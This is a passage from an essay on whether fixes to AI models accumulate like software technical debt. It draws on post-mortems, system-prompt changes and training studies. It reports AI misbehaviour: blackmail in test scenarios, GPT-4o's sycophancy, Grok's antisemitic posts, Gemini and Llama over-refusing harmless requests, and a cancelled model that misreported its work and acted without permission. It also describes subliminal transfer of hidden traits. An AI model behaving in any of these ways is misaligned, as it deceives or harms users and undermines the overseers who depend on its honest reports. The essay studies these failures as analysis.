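Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls some of these instructions "hot fixes" and thinks one of them harmed the writing of Fable 5 and Opus 5. In that instruction, Anthropic strongly discouraged bullet points without giving a reason, and he found that the models wrote dense paragraphs that read like lists without the bullets. The Fable 5.1 prompt allows bullets where they help and discourages formatting in personal conversations, where it can feel too formal. Breunig did not test the effect of the old rule, and the models' training may explain the style better.

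### Too many instructions

Each added instruction gives a model another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model follows each instruction 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will follow ten instructions without a mistake 90% of the time, 50 instructions 61% of the time and 100 instructions 37% of the time. This calculation overstates the problem for a typical prompt, since most instructions have no bearing on a given answer, but understates it if instructions contradict each other.

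In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic describes requests to Claude Code, its coding agent, that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicting instructions came from different sources, which included the system prompt, reusable instruction files and the user's message. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to spend more effort on it.

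Anthropic then deleted over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. In the old prompt, Anthropic told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. It knew this was sometimes wrong but accepted this because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new instruction is "Write code that reads like the surrounding code". Some of the deleted text, such as the guidance on code review, moved into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, so the total volume of instructions fell by less than the 80% figure suggests.

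Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that Claude Code's prompt for Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. The smaller Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still had a 2,094-word prompt with every rule intact, so Anthropic has at least two versions to maintain. If weaker models still need the old rules, those rules were not simply a mistake.

Pruning began earlier and more cautiously. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found that Anthropic removed 26 lines and added seven in September 2025, apparently because a new model no longer needed some of the hot fixes. An Anthropic engineer quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* said that prompts were short for early models, grew as models became better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again.

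A project can have too few instructions. In the study of open-source projects that adopted coding agents, code became complex faster in the projects with the least written configuration. Anthropic advises developers to keep their instruction files brief and use most of the space for what is unexpected in their code. A capable model can work out common practice, but it cannot guess that a team keeps all its type definitions in one file.

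### Rules for a whole company

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. It is written mainly for people to read, and OpenAI also uses it to guide training and evaluation. One new version had 63 pages, up from around ten, according to techyes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. These added principles for agents, a section on users' real-world relationships and a section on teenagers, among other things. Only the last update mentions deleting anything, which was outdated guidance for models that could not reason at length before answering.

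OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a rule that became outdated. The company used to advise models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, but newer models learn to do this during reinforcement learning, so the advice is unnecessary.

OpenAI nevertheless defends having many explicit rules. It argues that a clever model might work out the right answer to a mathematics problem from a short goal, but that people disagree about the value judgements involved in being "helpful and safe". Written rules let the public debate those judgements and let users tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intentional. This is a good reason to publish rules, whether or not the model needs them, but a weaker reason to train a model on each rule separately.

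### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Anthropic has tried teaching more general principles, and wrote a document called a constitution that describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of correcting the behaviour in the blackmail scenarios and two similar ones, using Claude Sonnet 4.

| Added training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
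|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as the row above |

The advice examples were much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools and nothing to gain. Training on them produced the same improvement with 28 times less data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test without a matching improvement on other measures. This worries Kutasov and colleagues because it also makes the remaining problem harder to detect. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after such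 training, but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike the training examples.

Giving reasons may not explain the whole difference. Claude made the advice examples by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as bad as with no correction. A better-written answer differs from a poor one in many ways. Anthropic also wrote the constitution, the training data and the main tests. Still, the gap between 15% and 3% is large, and in both cases the model in the examples had chosen the right action.

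In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. A study by the Anthropic Fellows Program, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, also found that models followed their intended values better in new situations if they were trained on explanations of those values before examples.

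Principles that cover many cases should slow the growth of corrective data, because developers need fewer examples for each new fault. They can't replace every special case, since a model can't work out from general principles that a helpline has closed. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a particular fault when the problem is narrow, such as one specific trick for getting round the safeguards.

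### Who knows why a correction is there

In February 2026 the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Two months later Anthropic dropped the ban for Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumed that the new model no longer overused the words. In September the ban appeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1, this time with the explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous". By the end of October it was also in the prompt for Opus 5. Breunig guessed that the habit was hard to train out, or that somebody had reported it too late. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the old habit came back or the newer models developed it separately.

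Deletions are just as hard to interpret. The prompt for Fable 5 told the model not to thank people merely for reaching out or encourage them to keep talking, and Anthropic removed this rule for Fable 5.1. Breunig thought the rule might have made conversations end abruptly or, in the worst case, reduced use of the product. Deleted rules may also have moved to unpublished instructions. Willison noticed that Anthropic had dropped its published guidance on when the model may end an abusive conversation, but when he asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules and attributed them to an unpublished part of its instructions.

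People inside the companies know much more, but the knowledge is spread among them. Dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that "Nobody can fit the full set of behaviors" in their head, along with the training process and its consequences. In Naur's terms, no single person has the theory of the system. Writing down the reason for an instruction makes it much easier to tell when to remove it. Until Opus 4.7, Anthropic's prompt included a line naming the US president, because the models' training data ended too early for them to know reliably. Once a newer model had learned the fact in training, the line was clearly unnecessary.

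When nobody remembers why a line is in a prompt, a developer can delete it and rerun the evaluations, although this only reveals faults that the evaluations cover. Training data takes much more work to check. To learn whether Olmo 3 still benefits from those 7,000 OpenAssistant conversations, Ai2 would have to repeat at least part of its post-training without them.

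## Fixes to deployed models that caused new public failures

Users tend to find the faults that evaluations miss. Several AI companies have published post-mortems explaining changes that made a released product worse. These are the best evidence of how corrections go wrong, because only the company can see its full record of changes, but the company also decides what to include.

Unauthorised changes are a different problem from fixes that go wrong. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed an employee for an unapproved edit to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the edit made Grok block results that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, xAI blamed another "unauthorized modification" when Grok brought up claims of white genocide in South Africa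 in posts on almost any topic. Both episodes show weak control over who can edit a prompt, but they aren't evidence about whether well-meant corrections do harm. Outages aren't either, because the model's behaviour is unchanged when service returns.

### A rule applied too widely

In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini app's ability to generate images of people, within three weeks of launching it. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had been trying to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, which had produced violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Because Google has users all over the world, it also wanted a request for football players, for example, to return people of a range of ethnicities.

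The tuning that produced this range also applied to requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. Over time the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) reports that it often blocked requests for images of white people. After a backlash, Google turned the feature off and promised extensive testing before bringing it back. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also promised staff better launch procedures.

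Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, did not say whether Google tuned the model by training it or by adding an instruction. Either could have caused the failure. In the two-weight network, a correction about medicines spread to paint because both questions involved mixing. An instruction to vary the people in every picture would also affect cases it shouldn't if nobody wrote down the exceptions.

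### A reward that tipped the balance

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memories of users, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, since a thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

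Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a grader scores a candid answer and a flattering one, and two new signals each lean slightly towards flattery:

| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.70 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.75 | 0.70 | Candid |
| Primary and a second new signal | 0.75 | 0.65 | Candid |
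| All three | 0.80 | 0.85 | Flattering |

A developer who tests the new signals one at a time sees no problem with either. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, but none of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. The results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

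The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see from feedback and early usage that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its explanation is an "early assessment", and it published no experiment that removed the changes one by one, so the diagnosis is plausible but the evidence for which change mattered most is fairly weak.

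### A workaround that hid a second fault

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the models. Two were ordinary mistakes, a routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs and a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A repair exposed the third fault.

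A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one of the most likely. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most likely token even when a setting told it always to choose that one. Engineers added a workaround. The error occurred because the software calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers while the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.501 and another rounds it to 0.5. The program then looks for a token that reaches 0.501, finds none, and discards the most likely one. The Patriot battery's clock also failed because of rounding, but its error grew with time.

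On 26 August 2025 the engineers released a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some combinations of model and batch size (the number of requests processed together).

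The fault was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether a debugging tool was switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. User reports drove the investigation. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic reversed the rewrite and switched to an exact method, which had become efficient enough to use.

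In technical debt terms, the engineers were repaying the principal on an old shortcut, as Cunningham advised. They knew why the workaround was there but not everything it did. Storey's decision records would not have helped much, because nobody could have recorded an effect that nobody intended. An automated test of the approximate method might have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of such tests and by Anthropic's plan to rely on more evaluations instead.

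This was an ordinary software maintenance failure. The weights never changed, so interference between them could not have caused it. It belongs in the comparison only because users could not tell whether the model or the server had gotten worse.

### Old instructions that came back

On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI changed code that feeds into the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. The change added retired instructions to Grok's prompt. Over the next day the chatbot praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and xAI disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change.

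xAI then removed lines from the prompt and tested the results, a method called ablation. It had listed 11 retired instructions and blamed three of them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes them. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The instruction about tone is another rule that somebody wrote too broadly. It is sensible in a friendly conversation, but in a hateful thread it asks for hate. xAI deleted the whole set, reworked the system, replayed the posts that had triggered the replies and said it would publish the new prompt.

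xAI did not explain what the change was meant to achieve, so it may not have been a correction. The company's diagnosis is also open to doubt, because it had changed the prompt a day earlier too. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the earlier edit told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that xAI removed the line on Tuesday, 8 July. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* notes that this line was separate from the retired ones. xAI blamed only the retired lines, and because the two edits came so close together, nobody outside the company can check how much each contributed.

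Old instructions could come back because somebody had retired them without deleting them from the code. A programmer takes the same small risk by commenting out a block of code in case it is useful later.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code reported that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes, each meant to fix something:

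| Fault to fix | Change | New failure |
|---|---|---|
| Long thinking made the program seem frozen | Default thinking effort lowered from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Returning to an idle session was slow | Old reasoning cleared after an hour without activity | The agent forgot its reasons and repeated itself |
| Opus 4.7 wrote too much | Word limits in the system prompt | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

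Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting because its tests had shown slightly less intelligence but much shorter waits for most tasks, and it judged that users would prefer that trade. It added notices reminding users that they could change the setting, but most stayed on the default and some kept complaining, so Anthropic reversed the decision.

Clearing old reasoning was a sound idea, but the code had a bug. It should have cleared the reasoning once, when a user came back to the session. Instead it did so at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave two models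 the faulty change to review, with all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

The word limits most resemble a patch to a model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which Anthropic also tried to reduce through training. The added instruction allowed at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing showed no bad results. It found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, though InfoQ (2026) cites a Reddit user who later found instructions about verbosity still in the prompt.

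The first two changes overlapped for 12 days and affected different groups of users, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The faults of August 2025 had looked similar. Users who think a model is slowly wearing out may therefore be seeing several separate mistakes at once.

### What the tests missed and how long repairs took

As far as their accounts show, none of these companies skipped testing altogether, but in most cases the tests did not cover the harm. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, Anthropic's first set of evaluations could not detect the harm from the word limits, and Google had not allowed for historical scenes when tuning its model. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and will keep removing lines to test their effect.

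| Change | In use from | Reversed or switched off | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | Early February 2024 | By 23 February | Up to 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 days |
| Grok's retired instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours |
| Rewritten serving code for Claude | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 days |
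| Claude Code's lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code's clearing of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Most of this time went into noticing the problem and finding its cause. OpenAI took about three days to decide that the GPT-4o update was bad and one day to undo it. Fixes can also be slow to spread. Anthropic corrected the routing error on 4 September 2025, but the fix did not reach every cloud service that offers Claude until 18 September.

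After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to hold back models with faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if their numerical test results looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model gave up on tasks less readily, but it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

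Jain described a trade-off between staying within a task's limits and persisting when the task gets difficult. This suggests that training against laziness encouraged the overreach, although the report includes no experiment to confirm it. The episode looks like the same kind of side effect as the others, except that OpenAI found it before the public did. One cancelled release is modest evidence that the 2025 promise had some effect.

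Published cases also make corrections look riskier than they are. A company writes a post-mortem after people notice a failure, and has little reason to write about a correction that worked. OpenAI's account mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each often made up of many small adjustments, but describes in detail only the one that failed. If a company makes 1,000 corrections a year and one in 200 causes a visible problem, the public will hear only about the five that failed.

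### One bad change or many

If corrections to AI products accumulate as Lehman thought changes to programs do, each one should make the next more likely to go wrong. Most of these cases do not need that explanation. Lowering Claude Code's effort was a single decision, and reversing it fixed the problem. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o brought back what OpenAI called more balanced responses, so most of the damage came from the last update, even though the changes in that update interacted with each other. Google's problem may have been more gradual, since Raghavan wrote that the model grew too cautious "over time", but he gave no dates or measurements.

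Some of the failures depended on older material. Grok's came from instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted, and the fault in Claude's serving code surfaced when engineers removed an eight-month-old workaround. Anthropic says the word limits hurt Claude Code "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same instruction might have done less harm in a shorter prompt. This case is the closest to Lehman's law, because the text already in the prompt seems to have made an addition more harmful.

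The tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins is the best example of a side effect that built up over several models. It began with the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, and later models probably picked it up from answers that earlier ones had written. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had removed the reward too late to affect it. In the meantime, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent to curb the habit. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

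But the reward served a new feature and did not directly correct a fault. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argued that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Offering a choice of personalities is a natural response to that problem. If that is why OpenAI did so, the goblins were an indirect result of the flattery, but OpenAI has not drawn this connection.

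Post-mortems are also unlikely to reveal accumulation. Investigators start from a sudden rise in complaints and look for a recent change that explains it, so they are likely to find one. A slow decline with no clear starting date might never prompt an investigation. To detect accumulation, a company would have to record how many corrections it makes and how often they cause new faults, then check whether that rate rises as corrections accumulate. None of these accounts includes such figures.

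## Does the comparison hold for models trained afresh?

Long before language models became products, engineers at Google argued that machine learning systems are especially prone to technical debt. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Machine Learning* that such systems very easily run up huge maintenance costs. In a longer 2015 version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues summarized entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

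Suppose the online shop trains a model to predict which orders customers will return, using the price, the type of product and the age of the customer's account. If the shop adds the delivery time as a fourth input, training may also change how much weight the model gives to the other three. Sculley and colleagues thought this happens whether the owner retrains the whole model or updates it gradually, so training afresh doesn't remove this entanglement.

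But an entangled system ages only if changes to it make later changes harder. If every change has side effects of about the same size, the hundredth change is no harder than the first, and debt does not build up.

### One model trained to correct another

Sculley and colleagues described one way this happens, which they called a correction cascade. An owner has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. The quick solution is to train a small model that learns to adjust the original model's output.

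In an invented example, the shop has a model that predicts three days for every domestic delivery, though parcels take two. The shop then starts selling abroad, where parcels take seven days, and a programmer trains a small model that learns to add four days to the original prediction. Later, another small model learns to add two more days for remote islands, where parcels take nine. Finally, somebody corrects the original model to predict two days for domestic deliveries.

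| Destination | Real time | Prediction before the improvement | Prediction after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
| Abroad | 7 days | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Remote islands | 9 days | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 |

The average error doubles, from a third of a day to two-thirds, because the corrections had been compensating for the original model's mistake. A manager who looks only at the average would reject the improvement. Sculley and colleagues called this an "improvement deadlock". They suggested either giving the original model the destination as an input, so that it learns all the cases itself, or training a separate model.

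A filter that a developer tunes on one language model's replies is a similar correction. If the next model words its replies differently, the filter may block the wrong answers even though the model has improved.

Sculley and colleagues described other ways for debt to build up outside a model. "Undeclared consumers" are systems that use a model's output without its owner knowing, so the owner can't tell what a change will break. Inputs can also stay in use after the reason for including them has passed. In one example, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones as inputs to ease the move. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products, and a year later somebody deletes the code that supplies them. Owners can find unnecessary inputs by leaving out each one in turn, a test Ai2 didn't have the resources to run on every dataset for Olmo 3. A model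 can also influence its own future training data, creating a feedback loop.

All of this rests on experience, without measurements. The examples are systems that choose adverts, flag spam or recommend products. Their engineers picked the inputs one by one, which nobody does for a language model.

### Why a new model could be a clean start

A new pretraining run discards the old weights, and with them every correction trained into them and any loss of plasticity. This resembles rewriting a program from scratch but avoids much of the work, because the new model learns most of the old abilities from data the developer already has.

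Weights also have no intended design to erode. Perry and Wolf's definition of erosion applies only where somebody has chosen constraints, such as the rule that the shop's screens must not call storage directly. Nobody decides which weights should handle which questions, so a correction can't break such a rule.

New models are usually better, too. Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates within open model families in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, and average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in each. Safety has often improved too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that Claude and GPT models broke safety rules less often with each later release, though the trend was less steady for Gemini and Qwen.

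These improvements are strong evidence that models aren't wearing out, but weaker evidence against Lehman's law, which is about how hard a program is to change. A company that spends more on every generation could improve its models even if each correction took more work than before.

### What survives a new generation

Many releases do not begin with new pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for the training data and known limitations. Corrections made to the older model's weights could carry over into a release like this.

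Even a model with new weights needs data, tests and ordinary code. Sculley and colleagues estimated that machine-learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system, and the rest would be code connecting it to everything else. This connecting code can contain shortcuts that depend on one model. Selvanayagam and colleagues classified 143 comments admitting technical debt in language-model projects and put 22.4% into three new categories: workarounds for the model or its supporting software, dependence on a particular model, and performance shortcuts.

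Few developers publish exactly what they reuse, so the following table generalises from the cases in which they have.

| Component | After new pretraining | Who can inspect it | How to clean it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Discarded, but kept in releases built on the same base | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public, though the numbers are hard to interpret | Pretrain again |
| Training text and examples | Partly reused | Usually only the developer | Filter or delete them, then retrain |
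| Text and ratings from earlier models | Reused if they stay in the mixture | Usually only the developer | Filter out visible habits; hidden traits are harder to remove |
| Reward models and graders | Can be reused | Usually only the developer | Compare their scores for different answers to the same problem |
| Evaluations and specifications | Mostly carried over | Partly public | Revise them and delete outdated items |
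| System prompts | Carried over with edits | Anyone, at companies that publish them | Remove lines one at a time and test |
| Filters | Can outlast the model they were tuned on | Usually only the developer | Retune them on the new model's replies |
| Surrounding code | Carried over | The developer | Restructure and test it like other software |
| Customers' prompts and programs | Carried over | The customers | Retest them on each new version |

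Some habits seem to persist within a company's models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour was more stable within a model family than between families, over several generations. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, over-refusal stayed high, rising from 6.6% to 8.6%, while it stayed low in Qwen models. This may only mean that Meta deliberately kept the same policy, which wouldn't be technical debt. In the health-robot tests, however, there was almost no difference between families after researchers allowed for each model's size and release date.

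Weaknesses seem to persist less in models trained afresh. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that made four generations of Google's Gemma models give harmful answers. Prompts that worked on one generation seldom worked on another. If old faults had simply accumulated, more of the prompts should have kept working. However, prompts fitted closely to one model might fail on another for unrelated reasons.

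### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers increasingly use models to write and grade training data, so one model's habits can pass to newly trained models. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models probably spread partly in this way. Developers can search training data for creature words, but some traits can pass through data that never mentions those traits.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. In some cases, the student then named cats as its favourite animal much more often than before. In their experiments, the trait passed only between models that shared a base or already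 behaved alike.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the chain to ten generations. They trained a model with seven billion weights to prefer owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences the owl-preferring model had generated. Each new copy then generated the numbers for the next. Only the numbers passed from one generation to the next, not the weights. Even so, 55.6% of answers mentioned owls in the first generation after the teacher, and 21.1% did in the tenth. The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers.

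An ordinary test could miss the trait. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned every generation with the model's default system prompt. When they removed that prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, though measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait. The researchers chose two of the three chains because the teachers' output suited the experiment, so the percentages don't describe a typical case.

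The trait also faded, which matters for the comparison with software. Suppose each generation acquires one new quirk with a strength of 1 and passes on 90% of the strength of every old one. The total then approaches

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

and stops growing. Ninety per cent is close to the rate at which Vo and colleagues' later generations kept mentioning owls, although the first step lost much more. Complexity in Lehman's law has no such ceiling, because nothing fades unless somebody does the clean-up.

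Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is robust. LoRA saves compute during fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. They found that the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. However, the original experiments also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

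New pretraining may block this route. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of three animal preferences passed between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. The main doubt is whether this holds for ordinary text, which different models represent more similarly than they do number sequences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes traits that survived in careful paraphrases, but only two of the five passed strongly, and the teacher and student were the same small model. Vo and colleagues cite a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which traits did pass between different kinds of model through ordinary language.

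A preference can also pass from one model to another through ratings. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge model a favourite animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers that a student model wrote. The student never saw any text from the judge, but its preference still moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 combinations of models, animals and types of list that passed their checks. The shifts were small, and an effect of the size they give as an example changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Judges from another model family had no detectable effect. A developer who reuses an old reward model on closely related new models therefore has some reason to check it, but the danger looks modest.

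Researchers have also begun to test remedies. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a modified training method reduced the transfer while still teaching the model much of what the data was meant to teach. Paraphrasing the data often failed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that finds and blocks hidden traits without harming performance on the task. These experiments used small models with simple preferences, so it is unclear how well the remedies would work on a company's full training mixture.

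### What would count as drift

If corrections to AI models build up like changes to a program, at least one of three things should get worse over successive versions. We call this drift.

One sign that the comparison holds would be an increase in the corrective data developers need for each fault they remove. To test this, a company would have to correct the same kind of fault in several successive models, using the same training method, and count the examples each model needs. Total training data would be a poor measure, because Ai2's mixtures grew mainly to teach new abilities. The method has to stay the same because a better one can reduce the data needed. Anthropic's advice examples, for instance, corrected Claude with far less data than scenarios close to the test did.

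Another sign would be old corrections that a developer cannot remove without bringing back faults or causing new ones. So far there is some evidence against this for prompts, since Anthropic made a large cut to Claude Code's system prompt with no measurable harm on its evaluations. Training data is harder to test. Ai2 has dropped whole datasets between model generations, but it changed much else at the same time, so we can't tell what effect those datasets had.

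Drift could also appear as more regressions in each release, meaning things that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu call these negative flips, and measure them as a rate:

negative flip rate = old answers that were right and are now wrong / old answers that were right

Suppose the old model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 760, so accuracy has risen by six percentage points. If the new model fails 70 of the questions that the old one got right, the negative flip rate is 10%, and the new model must correctly answer 130 questions that the old one missed.

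Some flips are inevitable, just as two equally good students rarely miss exactly the same questions on an exam. A high flip rate in one update is therefore weak evidence of drift, but a rate that kept rising over many comparable updates would be much stronger evidence.

### Regressions between versions

Sheng and Lu found negative flips, where a new model fails a problem the old one solved, in updates that raised average accuracy. On one small set of programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems that counted, depending on the update, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those. Each update therefore lost at least 8% of the earlier successes. All the models were fairly small, and each answered a problem only once.

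In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) followed longer series of models, including several 2026 releases. They had the models grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and counted a grade as correct if it matched a person's. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the model.

| Update | Grades that went from right to wrong, as a share of all grades | As a share of the old model's correct grades |
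|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | about 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 22.6% | about 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | about 5% |

Yu and colleagues describe the figures in the middle column as shares of the old model's correct grades, but their accuracy scores add up only if the figures are shares of all grades. The last column converts them to shares of the old model's correct grades. By that measure, the losses are considerably larger than the published percentages suggest.

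The pattern still counts against drift. The largest losses came with big changes of generation, and the smallest came between two close releases in a series that Google had updated several times since May 2026. If small updates left technical debt, regressions should have grown as the series went on, but they declined. But the later Flash models were not better at the task. On one of the two test sets, accuracy fell from a peak of 48.3% with version 3.6 to 46.7% with version 3.8.

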